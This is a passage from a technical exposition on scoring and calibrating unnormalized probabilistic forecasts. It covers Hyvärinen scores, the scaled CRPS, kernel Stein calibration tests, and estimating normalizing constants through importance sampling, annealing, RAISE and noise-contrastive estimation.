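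A harder test used 1,000 simulated financial returns whose volatility changes over time. It compared a model in which one hidden process drives the volatility, as in the simulation, with a model that has two. The simpler model did better on both criteria. The Hyvärinen factor varied more between runs than the other criterion, especially after extreme returns, so estimating it to the same precision may take more computation.

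Another comparison used three models of a red kangaroo population in New South Wales and 41 pairs of counts made between 1973 and 1984. The Hyvärinen factor favoured a random walk over models with exponential or limited growth, as an earlier analysis with Bayes factors had done, but nobody knows which model is right. Widening the prior on the growth rate from ±10 to ±100 cut the exponential model's Bayes factor to a tenth of its value, while any effect on its Hyvärinen score was too small to distinguish from computational noise.

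When the data have no natural order, scoring one outcome at a time is a problem because different orderings give different totals, though the averages agree in large samples. For small samples, Shao and colleagues suggest averaging over several random orderings, which takes more computation.

### Objections

In *A discussion of "Bayesian model selection based on proper scoring rules"*, Grazian, Masiani and Robert (2015) object that nobody knows how large a difference in Hyvärinen score has to be before it counts as strong evidence. In *Rejoinder to "Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules"*, Dawid and Musio (2015) reply that a proper score is a loss, and that anyone with a real decision to make should use the score that decision implies. This is true, but it doesn't help someone who chose the Hyvärinen score only to avoid a normalizing constant. They can still test whether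 the average difference in score is zero, but they can't convert the difference into odds.

Grazian and colleagues also report that the method often failed to identify data from a Pareto distribution when the alternative was a normal one, while the Bayes factor always succeeded. This is probably because a Pareto density starts abruptly at its minimum value, so the boundary condition fails and the Hyvärinen score isn't proper. The score also can't be used with the Laplace distribution, whose density has a sharp corner at its peak. But in Grazian and colleagues' simulations with linear models, even the joint score reliably found the true model. Dawid and Musio find this puzzling, given their own analysis.

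In another discussion, Hans and Peruggia found the Hyvärinen score more sensitive to outliers than the log score. Dawid and Musio accept that avoiding the normalizing constant may conflict with protecting against outliers, and say that no homogeneous score has good robustness properties. The second claim seems too strong, since Ehm and Gneiting's log-cosh score is homogeneous and limits the loss from an outlier.

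Katzfuss and Bhattacharya asked whether a rescaled score could substitute for the Bayes factor. Dawid and Musio are doubtful, because if the outcome is a length, the Hyvärinen score has units of one over length squared, so its size depends on the unit of length the evaluator uses.

### Records with different spreads

Changing the units of a whole record multiplies every Hyvärinen score by the same number, so it doesn't affect the forecasters' ranking. Problems arise when some outcomes are much more predictable than others. Suppose a forecaster always has the right mean but quotes twice the true variance.

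| Rule | Excess when the true standard deviation is 0.1 | Excess when it is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Log score (nats) | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| Hyvärinen score | 12.5 | 0.00125 |
| CRPS | 0.0020 | 0.20 |

The relative error is the same in both columns, and so is the log score excess. In the predictable case, the Hyvärinen excess is 10,000 times larger and the CRPS excess is 100 times smaller.

Suppose half the outcomes are predictable. Forecaster A states twice the true variance for these and is right about the rest, while forecaster B is right about these and states four times the true variance for the rest. A has the lower average CRPS and the lower average log loss, with an excess log loss of 0.05 against B's 0.16. B has the lower average Hyvärinen score, with an excess of 0.0014 against A's 6.25. If A instead states four times the true variance for the predictable outcomes and B states twice the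 true variance for the rest, B does better under the log and Hyvärinen scores and A does better under the CRPS.

The same thing happens among the coordinates of a single multivariate outcome. Pressure in pascals dominates temperature in the energy score but contributes almost nothing to the Hyvärinen score.

Multiplying each Hyvärinen score by the forecaster's quoted variance cancels the units but makes the rule improper. For outcomes from N(0, 1) and a forecast N(0, c), the expected score becomes 1/(2c) − 1, so the forecaster does best by quoting an enormous variance. The multiplier has to come from something other than the forecast being scored, such as the spread of past outcomes or a reference forecast. The rule remains proper as long as the evaluator fixes the multiplier before the outcome occurs and the forecaster can't influence it.

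### The scaled CRPS

*Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules* (Bolin and Wallin, 2019) defines local scale invariance. Suppose the true distribution has standard deviation σ, and a forecast's centre and spread are off by a small fraction t of σ. The forecast's expected score is then worse than the true distribution's by roughly a constant times t², and the rule is locally scale invariant if that constant doesn't depend on σ. The log score has this property, but the CRPS and the Hyvärinen score don't, because their constants are proportional to σ and 1/σ² respectively.

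They also propose a version of the CRPS that has the property. With D = E|Y − Y′|, the average distance between two draws from the forecast, the scaled CRPS is

S(x, Q) = E|Y − x| / D + ½ ln D.

The first term measures the error relative to the forecaster's stated spread. On its own it would reward vague forecasts, and the second term prevents this. The proof that the rule is proper uses D₀, the average distance between two real outcomes. The CRPS divergence is never negative, so the average distance from a draw to an outcome is at least ½(D + D₀). The expected score is therefore at least ½ + D₀/(2D) + ½ ln D. This bound is lowest at D = D₀, and the honest forecast attains that minimum.

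Forecasting a normal distribution with twice the true variance now adds 0.039 to the expected loss whatever the true spread, so the scaled CRPS agrees with the log score about A and B in both versions of the example. It also penalizes a forecast with a quarter of the true variance (0.235) more heavily than one with four times the true variance (0.137), while the ordinary CRPS does the reverse. A forecaster who claims certainty and is wrong has an infinite loss.

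Bolin and Wallin simulated 500 series of 600 outcomes whose volatility varied, and counted how often each rule gave the better score to the true model than to one with the wrong spread. The scaled CRPS and the log score did almost equally well, and the CRPS did considerably worse. Like the CRPS, the scaled version can be estimated from draws from the forecast alone. The same construction works for the energy score in several dimensions. However, the estimated score is biased when there are few draws, because it divides by an estimate of D and takes the estimate's logarithm.

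Scale invariance isn't always desirable. Bolin and Wallin give the example of forecasting the number of disease cases in each county. A 10% error matters more in a large county because it affects more people, but a scale-invariant rule wouldn't give it more weight. The evaluator has to decide whether absolute or relative errors matter.

### Changing coordinates

Many quantities have more than one natural scale. A chemist may record a concentration x or its logarithm y = ln x. The log score ranks forecasters the same way on both scales, because converting the density adds a term that depends only on the outcome, and so is the same for every forecaster, to each loss.

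The CRPS adds up the same squared errors over the same thresholds, but the logarithm changes the spacing of the thresholds, so errors at low concentrations count for more. For the Hyvärinen score, the gap between the true and forecast log-density gradients with respect to x equals the gap with respect to y divided by x, so the divergence in x weights each squared gap in y by 1/x².

Suppose ln x follows N(0, 1). One forecaster centres ln x on 0.6 instead of 0, and another centres it correctly but doubles the variance.

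| Mistake | Excess log loss | Excess Hyvärinen in ln x | Excess Hyvärinen in x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 0.6 too high | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.33 |
| Variance doubled | 0.10 | 0.125 | 4.62 |

The second forecaster scores better than the first when the outcome is expressed as ln x, but worse when it is expressed as x. In x, most of the penalty comes from very low concentrations, where doubling the variance distorts the gradient most.

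Parry and colleagues show that every local rule in one coordinate has an exact equivalent in any other. An evaluator can therefore use whichever coordinate is convenient, provided they convert both the rule and the forecast. Converting the forecast from x to y changes its energy function from E(x) to E(x) − ln(dx/dy). Leaving out the second term would change the forecast itself, not just its normalizing constant.

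The theory does not determine which coordinate to use, and Dawid and Musio offer no definitive guidance beyond considering what happens at the boundaries. For positive quantities, logarithms have the further advantage that a change of units only shifts ln x, which leaves the Hyvärinen score unchanged. Before anyone makes a forecast, the evaluator should announce the coordinate, any multipliers, and whether they will score outcomes jointly or in sequence. Otherwise, they could decide which of the two forecasts in the table wins by picking the coordinate after seeing them.

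## Testing calibration without the normalizing constant

Comparing two forecasters' average losses shows which is lower, but not whether either forecaster is calibrated. Suppose tomorrow's temperature differs from its seasonal average by the sum of two independent parts, each following N(0, 1), and today's observations reveal the first part, m. Forecaster A ignores the observations and always quotes N(0, 2), which is calibrated. Forecaster B uses them but is overconfident, quoting N(m, ½) when the correct forecast is N(m, 1). The miscalibrated B has the better expected log score, 1.57 nats against 1.77, while A has the better expected Hyvärinen score, −0.25 against 0.

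### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Bröcker (2008) shows in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that the expected loss of any strictly proper rule on a finite set of outcomes splits into uncertainty, discrimination and miscalibration. Waghmare and Ziegel give the general version described earlier.

Let P_Q be the distribution of outcomes on the occasions when the forecaster quotes Q, and let P̄ be the distribution of outcomes overall. On the occasions with forecast Q, the average loss is H(P_Q) + d(P_Q, Q). Someone who quoted P̄ on those occasions would average H(P_Q) + d(P_Q, P̄), and someone who always quotes P̄ has an expected loss of H(P̄). Averaging over all the forecasts and eliminating H(P_Q) gives

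expected loss = H(P̄) − E d(P_Q, P̄) + E d(P_Q, Q).

The three terms are uncertainty, discrimination (which Bröcker calls resolution) and miscalibration (which he calls reliability). A larger reliability term means worse calibration, despite its name.

| Rule | Uncertainty | B's resolution | B's reliability term | B's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score (nats) | 1.77 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1.57 |
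| Hyvärinen score | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

A has no resolution and no miscalibration, so A's expected loss equals the uncertainty. B's extra information outweighs B's overconfidence under the log score but not under the Hyvärinen score. Bröcker points out that no general rule determines how a score will rank two unreliable forecasters, even if one has all the other's information.

Relabelling the forecasts, as in the cloudy-day example, can remove the reliability term but can't recover information that the forecaster never used. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give this lost information its own term. They also note that averaging several calibrated forecasters generally doesn't produce a calibrated one, so an ensemble needs its own calibration check.

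The reliability term is a natural measure of calibration error, and every proper rule supplies one. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, calls these proper calibration errors and extends them beyond classification. For the Hyvärinen score, the calibration error is

½ E|∇ ln p_Q(Y) − ∇ ln q(Y)|²,

where p_Q is the density of P_Q. The forecast's normalizing constant cancels as usual. The difficulty is p_Q, because a forecaster who quotes whole distributions rarely quotes exactly the same one twice. An evaluator then has a single outcome from which to estimate each p_Q.

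### Calibration of whole distributions

*Calibration tests beyond classification* (Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten, 2022) defines a model as calibrated, for any kind of outcome, if P_Q = Q for almost every forecast Q it issues, where P_Q is the distribution of outcomes given that forecast. For a continuous quantity, the whole distribution of outcomes has to match the forecast, including its spread and any separate peaks.

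Many checks test something weaker than calibration. Suppose a forecaster's 50% intervals contain the outcome on 70% of summer days and 30% of winter days. Over the year they contain it half the time, even though the forecasts are miscalibrated in both seasons. In an example from Widmann and colleagues, a straight-line regression fitted to 100 points gave normal forecasts for 50 new ones. The quantiles looked nearly right, but their test rejected calibration at the 5% level.

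### Why the usual checks need probabilities or samples

A reliability diagram sorts yes-or-no forecasts into bins and plots how often the event happened in each bin against the stated probability. As Charpentier and Fernandes Machado note, the plot depends on the choice of bins. Spiegelhalter's z-test avoids bins. It multiplies the difference between each outcome and its stated probability p by 1 − 2p, adds up the results, and standardizes the total. The weight 1 − 2p is zero at p = ½, so the test can't detect a forecaster who says 50% too often. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026) describes the z-test as one of the most widely used formal calibration tests. Both methods need event probabilities, which an unnormalized model doesn't supply.

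For continuous outcomes, evaluators often use the probability integral transform, the probability that the forecast gave to values no higher than the outcome. If the forecasts are calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Computing one requires integrating exp(−E) up to the outcome and dividing by Z. Coverage checks have a similar problem. It is easy to tell from the energy alone whether an outcome falls in the region where E(y) is below some cutoff, but not what probability the forecast gives that region.

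An evaluator can use samples instead of the integral by drawing 99 values from the forecast and ranking the outcome's energy among theirs. If the forecast is calibrated and the energies are continuous, every rank from 1 to 100 is equally likely. This test doesn't require Z, but the draws must be independent and come from the forecast distribution. A calibrated model can fail the test if the draws come from a Markov chain that was stopped too early.

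Correct coverage also doesn't prove calibration, as the forecaster with the summer and winter errors shows. Glaser, Widmann and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fast and Scalable Score-Based Kernel Calibration Tests* that a calibrated model's highest-density regions contain the outcome at least as often as stated, so coverage below the stated level disproves calibration.

### The kernel calibration test

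Widmann and colleagues avoid estimating P_Q by comparing real outcomes with simulated ones. For each forecast Q and its outcome Y, let Z be a second outcome drawn from Q. The forecasts are calibrated if and only if (Q, Y) and (Q, Z) have the same distribution.

To compare the pairs, the test uses two kernels, which are measures of similarity. One, k(Q, Q′), compares forecasts, and the other, l(y, y′), compares outcomes. For each pair of occasions, the evaluator computes

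k(Q, Q′) × [l(y, y′) − E l(Z, y′) − E l(y, Z′) + E l(Z, Z′)],

and then averages over all pairs. If the forecasts are calibrated, real and simulated outcomes are interchangeable and the expected value is zero. With suitable kernels, it is positive for every miscalibrated model. The average is an unbiased estimate of the squared maximum mean discrepancy between the real and simulated pairs. The kernel k lets the test pool evidence from similar forecasts, so no forecast has to occur twice.

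The average will rarely be exactly zero, so the evaluator needs to know how large it could be by chance. A bootstrap estimates this by giving the occasions random weights and recomputing the average many times. The test rejects calibration at the 5% level if the real average exceeds 95% of the recomputed ones.

*Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) had introduced a version for forecasts over a finite set of classes. In its experiments, a common resampling method for testing the standard binned calibration error produced p-values that were too small on average, which makes false alarms too frequent.

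Unnormalized models create two obstacles for the kernel test. First, three of the terms in the bracket are averages over draws from the forecasts. Without a formula for these averages, the evaluator has to run a Markov chain for every forecast, and biased draws invalidate the test's 5% error rate. Second, common choices of the kernel k between forecasts use the maximum mean discrepancy or the Wasserstein distance (the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other). Both usually require draws from each forecast too.

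### A statistic that uses only gradients

Glaser and colleagues remove the first obstacle with an identity named after Charles Stein. Let w be the derivative of ln q, and let f be any smooth function for which q(y)f(y) vanishes at both ends of the line. If Y follows Q, then

E[w(Y)f(Y) + f′(Y)] = ∫ (q f)′ dy = 0.

For N(0, 1), w(y) = −y. Setting f(y) = 1 requires the outcomes to average zero, and setting f(y) = y requires their squares to average one. Other choices of f test other features of the distribution.

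If the outcomes instead follow P, and u is the derivative of ln p, integration by parts turns the same expectation into E[(w(Y) − u(Y))f(Y)]. The evaluator can therefore measure the gap between the gradients w and u without knowing u, which is needed to compute the Hyvärinen calibration error. A kernel Stein discrepancy is the largest such expectation over a family of functions f defined by the kernel l.

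Hyvärinen derived his score with the same integration by parts used for Stein discrepancies, but his score includes an unknown entropy. A Stein discrepancy is zero for a correct forecast, so an evaluator can test one forecaster without comparing forecasters. It also requires only first derivatives of the energy, so the evaluator doesn't have to compute the Laplacian.

In 2016, two groups turned this discrepancy into a test for a single distribution. Jitkrittum, Kanagawa and Schölkopf (2020) extended it to conditional forecasts in *Testing Goodness of Fit of Conditional Density Models with Kernels*, testing whether outcomes in each context x follow q(y | x). They applied the test to a model of where New York taxi passengers get out, given where they got in. A second version of the test also identifies the contexts in which the model fits badly.

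That is a stricter requirement than calibration. Forecaster A, who ignores today's observations, would fail it because the outcomes on a day with a given m follow N(m, 1), not N(0, 2). Glaser and colleagues observe that calibration is the special case in which the context is the forecast itself. They call the resulting method the kernel calibration-conditional Stein discrepancy test, or KCCSD test. For one-dimensional outcomes, each pair of occasions contributes

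k(Q, Q′) × [l w w′ + w ∂l/∂y′ + w′ ∂l/∂y + ∂²l/∂y∂y′].

Here w is the gradient of the first forecast's log-density at its outcome y, w′ is the gradient of the second's at y′, and l means l(y, y′). This is the older kernel test with a different kernel. With this kernel, all the averages over draws are exactly zero by Stein's identity.

The statistic is simplest when l is constant, which leaves only k(Q, Q′)w w′. For normal forecasts with variance 1, w is the forecast mean minus the outcome, so a pair contributes a positive amount when both forecasts miss on the same side. Suppose a forecaster is 1 degree too high in summer and 1 degree too low in winter. If k is also constant, these errors cancel and the expected statistic is zero, but it is about ½ if k is 1 for two forecasts from the same season and 0 otherwise. A kernel l that varies with the outcomes lets the test detect errors in spread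 and shape as well.

### Comparing forecasts at reference points

The second obstacle is the choice of k. The Fisher divergence compares two forecasts through their gradients, but averages the squared gap over draws from one of them. Glaser and colleagues replace those draws with points from a reference distribution ν that is easy to sample, such as a standard normal:

D(Q, Q′) = E|∇ ln q(X) − ∇ ln q′(X)|², with X drawn from ν.

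The kernel is then k(Q, Q′) = exp(−D/(2σ²)), where σ sets how close two forecasts must be to count as similar. For N(a, 1) and N(b, 1), the gradients differ by a − b everywhere, so D is (a − b)².

The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Draw the reference points from ν.
2. Compute each forecast's gradient at those points and at its own outcome.
3. Combine the gradients into k and the bracket for every pair of occasions, and average.
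4. Compare the average with the bootstrap threshold.

With 256 forecasts and ten reference points, this takes 2,816 gradient evaluations and no Markov chains. The remaining work is arithmetic on 32,640 pairs.

In many dimensions, a few reference points may give a poor estimate of D, so Glaser and colleagues also propose a version that smooths the gradients first. This version can be interpreted using Langevin dynamics, a random process that drifts towards low energy. If two such processes start from ν, one targeting Q and the other Q′, the smoothed distance measures how quickly their distributions begin to separate.

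They prove that both kernels are rich enough for the test to detect any sufficiently smooth miscalibration, given enough data. The proof assumes a bounded outcome space, which their examples with normal distributions don't have.

### Experiments

Glaser and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of synthetic normal forecasts. They repeated each experiment on 100 random datasets, with 500 bootstrap samples per test and a 5% significance level.

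When the forecasts were calibrated, the KCCSD test rejected them no more often than it should, apart from sampling noise. The measured rejection rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points with 100 datasets, which is too few to distinguish a 5% false alarm rate from a 7% one.

One miscalibrated model predicted the right mean but gave a variance of up to 11, instead of 1, for some inputs. The KCCSD test rejected this model in nearly 100% of datasets with at least 256 points, and the older kernel test needed fewer points to do so. This comparison favoured the older test, because all its averages have exact formulas when both the forecasts and the outcome kernel are Gaussian. Another model left out a small curve in the relationship between input and outcome, which shifted the mean by at most 0.4 standard deviations. The two tests performed very similarly on this model.

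The new test's advantage appears when the averages have no formula. Glaser and colleagues gave the older test calibrated forecasts but estimated its averages from only two draws of a Markov chain whose step size they hadn't tuned. The older test then produced too many false alarms. This is a very weak version of the older method, and a longer, well-tuned chain should reduce the problem. But the evaluator would need such a chain for every forecast and would have to know when each had run long enough.

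All these forecasts were normal distributions with known constants, so the tests can be checked against exact answers, but the results don't show how the KCCSD test performs on a neural energy function. The authors' main intended use is simulation-based inference, in which a model learns from simulator runs to infer scientific parameters from data, but the experiments include no such model. An overconfident model there can hide credible alternative hypotheses.

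### Which errors the test can miss

The reference distribution affects which forecasts the test pools. With a standard normal reference, D is 9 for the forecasts N(0, 1) and N(0, ¼), but only 0.00006 for N(0, 100) and N(0, 400). The kernel therefore treats the two vague forecasts as almost identical, so opposite errors in them could cancel. Glaser and colleagues suggest that when the forecasts are Bayesian posteriors, the prior may be a better reference than a standard normal.

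The test responds to functions that aren't distributions. Suppose outcomes follow N(0, 1) and l(y, y′) = exp(−(y − y′)²/2). If every forecast is the same, the expected statistic is 0.19 for the flat function f(y) = 1, about the same as for a normal forecast whose mean is off by 0.58 standard deviations. A reasonably large sample would be enough to detect either problem. But the statistic is also 0.19 for N(0, 100), compared with 1.73 for N(0, ¼), so the test, like the Hyvärinen score, is relatively lenient towards vague forecasts.

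The test also shares the insensitivity to the odds between separated regimes, as Glaser and colleagues acknowledge. In the machine example, with the same kernel l, moving both centres by 1 gives an expected statistic of about 0.39. Reversing the odds of failure gives less than 0.0000000001, so the test would almost never detect the reversal. Glaser and colleagues suggest that running the Langevin processes for longer before comparing them might produce kernels that overcome this weakness, but it is not known whether those kernels would be mathematically valid.

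A model can pass a calibration test and still be miscalibrated, even in ways that the test can detect. Suppose a forecaster's means are all 0.1 standard deviations too high. With 200 outcomes, a standard test designed for that kind of error would detect it only 29% of the time. A test for every kind of miscalibration will usually need more data. With a very large sample, the test rejects models whose errors are too small to matter. The size of the statistic is hard to interpret because it depends on the kernels and doesn't translate into an error in any event's probability.

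The procedure also assumes that the pairs of forecasts and outcomes are independent. Successive states of one weather record or one simulated environment usually aren't, so an evaluator would have to space the forecasts far apart, use separate runs, or use a bootstrap that accounts for the dependence.

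## Estimating the normalizing constant to recover the log score

An evaluator can instead estimate the normalizing constant Z and use the ordinary log score, E(x) + ln Z. This restores the link to event probabilities and to betting, but any error in ln Z shifts the score by the same amount.

### The cost of an error

If the estimate of ln Z is 1 nat too low, the model's log loss is 1 nat too low on every outcome. When all the outcomes share one Z, adding more outcomes doesn't average out the error, and after 100 outcomes the model's total log loss is 100 nats too low. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2014), in *Accurate and Conservative Estimates of MRF Log-likelihood using Reverse Annealing*, note that competing models often differ by only about one nat, so an error of that size can change which model scores better.

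Conditional forecasts have a different Z(c) for each context c, so the error in estimating ln Z(c) can also vary by context. Suppose a weather model's true log loss is 1.5 nats in calm conditions and 2.2 in storms, and the estimate of ln Z is 1 nat too low in storms only. The estimated log loss in storms is then 1.2 nats, so the model seems to forecast storms better than calm weather. Random errors partly cancel when averaged over many contexts, but the usual estimates tend to err in one direction.

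### Importance sampling

Let f = exp(−E) be the unnormalized density, and let g be a normalized density that is easy to sample and is positive wherever f is. Since Z = ∫ f(y) dy = ∫ g(y) [f(y)/g(y)] dy, the average of f/g over draws Yᵢ from g estimates Z:

Ẑ = (1/m) Σ f(Yᵢ)/g(Yᵢ).

This estimate is unbiased for any number of draws m, but it can still be wrong almost every time. In the machine example, readings centre on +5 with probability 0.8 and on −5 with probability 0.2. Let f be this density, so that Z = 1, and let g be N(5, 1). The ratio f/g at a point y is 0.8 + 0.2e^(−10y), which is 0.8 to many decimal places wherever draws from g are likely to fall. The evaluator therefore gets 0.8 almost every time, with no sign of random error. The missing 0.2 would come from draws near −5, which is ten standard deviations from the centre of g. The resulting log loss is 0.22 nats too low. With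 g = N(−5, 1), the estimate would be 0.2 and the log loss 1.61 nats too low.

Importance sampling also becomes inefficient in high dimensions, even without separate regimes. If the model is a standard normal and g has twice its variance, reaching a standard error of 10% takes about 16 draws in one dimension and about 177 million in 100 dimensions.

An unbiased estimate Ẑ of Z gives a biased estimate of ln Z. If Ẑ is equally likely to be 0.5Z or 1.5Z, it is right on average, but ln Ẑ is on average 0.14 below ln Z. Jensen's inequality guarantees that E[ln Ẑ] ≤ ln Z because the logarithm is concave. When the errors are small, the bias is about half the squared relative standard error, or 0.005 nats for a standard error of 10%. Because Ẑ is positive and averages Z, it can exceed 20Z at most one time in 20, but it can be far too low nearly every time. Both the bias and these large underestimates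 make the model's log score look better than it is.

Burda and colleagues point out that the bias is in the opposite direction for some models with hidden variables. These models are already normalized, but the probability of an outcome is a sum over all values of the hidden variables. The same methods then estimate this probability instead of a normalizing constant, so an underestimate makes the model look worse.

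### Annealed importance sampling

Annealed importance sampling, which Radford Neal introduced in 2001, goes from g to f through many intermediate functions, usually g^(1−β) f^β, with β rising from 0 to 1. Each run works as follows:

1. Draw a point from g and set its weight to 1.
2. Raise β slightly and multiply the weight by the ratio of the new function to the old one at the current point.
3. Move the point with a Markov chain step that leaves the new distribution unchanged.
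4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until β reaches 1.

The average final weight is an unbiased estimate of Z for any number of steps. In the 100-dimensional example, the logarithm of a single importance weight is on average 15 nats too low. With 100 intermediate steps, the shortfall would be about 0.12 nats if every Markov chain step gave an independent, exact draw. Real chains mix more slowly, so they need more steps and may still miss an important regime.

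### Bounding the error from the other side

Running the procedure backwards, from an exact draw of the model to g, gives an unbiased estimate of 1/Z. By the same reasoning as before, the estimate of ln Z is then too high on average and unlikely to be far too low. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) runs the procedure in both directions. If the two estimates of ln Z agree to within 1 nat, either one is very unlikely to be off by more than a few nats.

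The difficulty is getting the exact draw. Grosse and colleagues study models with hidden variables and simulate both the hidden values and the data, so the hidden values are an exact draw from their distribution given the data. This method doesn't work for real data, and an arbitrary energy function usually has no equivalent.

Draws from a Markov chain are not a safe substitute for exact draws from the model. In the machine example with g = N(5, 1), the reverse estimate averages g/f over draws from the model, and this ratio is 1.25 at normal readings and nearly 0 at failures. Exact draws, 80% of them normal, average 1 and give the correct Z = 1. Draws from a chain stuck in the normal regime average 1.25 and give Z = 0.8, the same wrong value as the forward estimate. Grosse and colleagues mention that very different algorithms have produced nearly the same value with high confidence when it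 was far from the truth.

Burda and colleagues avoid the exact draw by bounding the log loss of a slightly different forecast. Each annealing run ends at a possible outcome, so the procedure itself defines a normalized distribution over outcomes. Their reverse estimator, RAISE, starts at a test outcome and runs the chain back towards g. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of the probability that the forward procedure would generate that outcome, so the resulting estimate of the procedure's log loss is too high on average. With enough steps, the procedure's distribution approaches the model's.

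They tested both methods on restricted Boltzmann machines, which use hidden binary variables to define an energy for black-and-white images of handwritten digits. The table gives the estimated log loss in nats per image, using 100,000 intermediate distributions. "Uniform" and "base-rate" refer to the starting distribution g, and the base-rate version matches the average value of each pixel in the training images. The number of chain steps is the number used in training the model.

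| Model | Exact | Annealed, uniform | RAISE, uniform | Annealed, base-rate | RAISE, base-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hidden variables, 1 chain step | 164.50 | 164.51 | 165.33 | 164.50 | 164.11 |
| 500 hidden variables, 1 chain step | unknown | 106.52 | 150.78 | 124.09 | 124.77 |
| 500 hidden variables, 25 chain steps | unknown | 86.42 | 88.51 | 86.35 | 86.39 |

For the second model, annealing from the uniform start gave a log loss about 18 nats lower than annealing from the base rates. The estimate seemed to level off as the number of steps grew, which is usually a sign of convergence but was misleading here. The 44-nat gap between the two methods revealed the problem.

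In the first row, RAISE with the base-rate start gives a lower loss than the exact value. The model put 93% of its probability on a single configuration of the hidden variables, while the annealing procedure spread its probability more widely and forecast better. RAISE can therefore understate the loss of an energy function, but it is very unlikely to understate the loss of the procedure by much. An evaluator who will only use samples from the procedure can treat RAISE as a conservative log score.

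RAISE also takes more computation, because the evaluator has to repeat it for every outcome. Burda and colleagues ran it on only 100 test images. With ordinary annealing, the evaluator can estimate Z once and reuse it, but conditional forecasts need a separate estimate for each context.

### Noise-contrastive estimation

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, learn the constant by training a classifier. They mix real outcomes with artificial noise from a known density n, using ν noise points for each real outcome. The model is q(x) = exp(−E(x) − c), where c is a free parameter standing in for ln Z. The probability that a point x is real is

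h(x) = q(x) / (q(x) + ν n(x)),

and the loss is the classifier's log loss,

J = −E_P[ln h(X)] − ν E_n[ln(1 − h(W))],

where X is a real outcome and W is a noise point.

At each x, the best classifier has h = p/(p + νn), where p is the true density. If n is positive wherever outcomes can occur, this requires q = p. Since p integrates to one, the best q is normalized even though the calculation doesn't impose this. Lowering c to inflate the density no longer reduces the loss, because the classifier then gives noise too high a probability of being data. If the data and the noise both follow N(0, 1) and ν = 1, the correct q has a loss of 1.39. Multiplying q by 10 raises the loss to 2.49.

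In simulations with a model whose constant was known, Gutmann and Hyvärinen found that this method offered a better trade-off between computation and accuracy than the alternatives, including score matching and maximum likelihood with a constant estimated by importance sampling.

However, the learned c equals ln Z only if the model can match the true distribution. *Information criteria for non-normalized models* (2019) notes that the fitted function is generally not normalized. With the same data and noise, if the energy is x²/8, which corresponds to N(0, 4), the best c is 0.34 below ln Z. Using this c in the log score would make the model appear 0.02 nats better than the perfect forecast, when it is actually 0.32 nats worse.

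*A Family of Computationally Efficient and Simple Estimators for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2012) includes a related loss based on importance sampling:

−E_P[ln q(X)] + E_n[q(W)/n(W)].

The second term is the total mass of q, or Ze^(−c). The best c is therefore ln Z, even if the energy is wrong, and the loss becomes the log score plus one. But the ratio q/n can be very large at a few noise points, which makes the estimate unstable. The noise-contrastive gradient is more stable because it multiplies each term by a factor below one. As ν grows, the noise-contrastive loss approaches the importance-sampling loss, apart from terms that don't involve the forecast. This is consistent with the result in Gutmann's *NCE and its Generalizations* that, for correct models, the method becomes as efficient as maximum likelihood with enough noise.

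### Choosing the noise

The noise has to cover every regime. In the machine example with ν = 1, suppose the noise follows N(5, 1). A forecaster can reverse the odds of failure and choose c so that the density q is correct near +5 and 16 times too high near −5. Hardly any noise falls near −5, so the classifier correctly classifies those readings as real whether it uses q or the true density. The excess loss is below 0.000001, although q has a total mass of 4. If the noise follows the same distribution as the readings, the excess loss from reversing the odds is at least 0.26, whatever c the forecaster picks.

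Noise that is too broad is also a problem, because in many dimensions it almost never resembles an outcome, so even a crude model can tell them apart. Researchers therefore usually choose noise that resembles the data, often a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. *Learning neural trans-dimensional random field language models with noise-contrastive estimation* (2017) keeps the noise sentences close to real ones, uses 20 of them for each real sentence, and learns a separate constant for each sentence length. A world model with continuous contexts would need to learn c as a function of the context.

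*Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models* (2018) instead generates the noise from the observed data. Score matching is a limiting case of this method, so if the noise stays too close to each outcome, the method can become insensitive to the odds between regimes, as score matching is.

### Noise-contrastive estimation as a scoring rule

For a fixed noise density n and ratio ν, Nagai and Yano show that the following is a proper scoring rule:

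S(x, Q) = −ln h(x) − ν E_n[ln(1 − h(W))].

They also derive the rule as a log score for predicting a label, "real" or "noise". Their version uses the normalized density, but a forecaster can instead submit an energy and a claimed constant c. The true normalized density still has the lowest expected loss, and the evaluator never has to compute Z.

The auditor has to fix the noise distribution and ν in advance because they determine how much each mistake counts, which can change the ranking of imperfect forecasters. A forecaster who could choose the noise distribution would put it far from any plausible outcome, so that almost any forecast would get a loss near zero. The auditor should also draw the noise points only after receiving the forecasts. Otherwise a forecaster could lower the density at those points and inflate it everywhere else.

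### Recent methods

*Contrastive Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models* (2026) puts a prior on Z and uses the classification likelihood to update it along with the model's parameters. This gives a measure of uncertainty about Z, which a single fitted c does not provide. But the measure assumes that the model is correct, so it may not cover the error in the N(0, 4) example.

The diffusive classification loss of January 2026 trains a model to identify how much noise each point contains, in effect using each noise level as the noise distribution for the others. OuYang and colleagues state that the offset they learn at each level is not the true logarithm of the normalizing constant. The loss only determines the levels' masses relative to one another. If the density at one level is known exactly, such as the normal distribution at the highest noise level, it can be used to set the masses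 of the others. They note that their method can incorporate such densities.

The relative masses are useful on their own, as in the free-energy estimate described earlier. OuYang and colleagues also used the learned energies to simulate two molecules, alanine dipeptide and the small protein chignolin. Their results were comparable to those of a method that penalizes violations of the equation governing how the density changes with noise, and their training was 1.5 to 2.5 times faster. None of these applications needs an absolute value of Z, so the results don't test whether the energies would give an accurate log score.

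### When to trust an estimated log score

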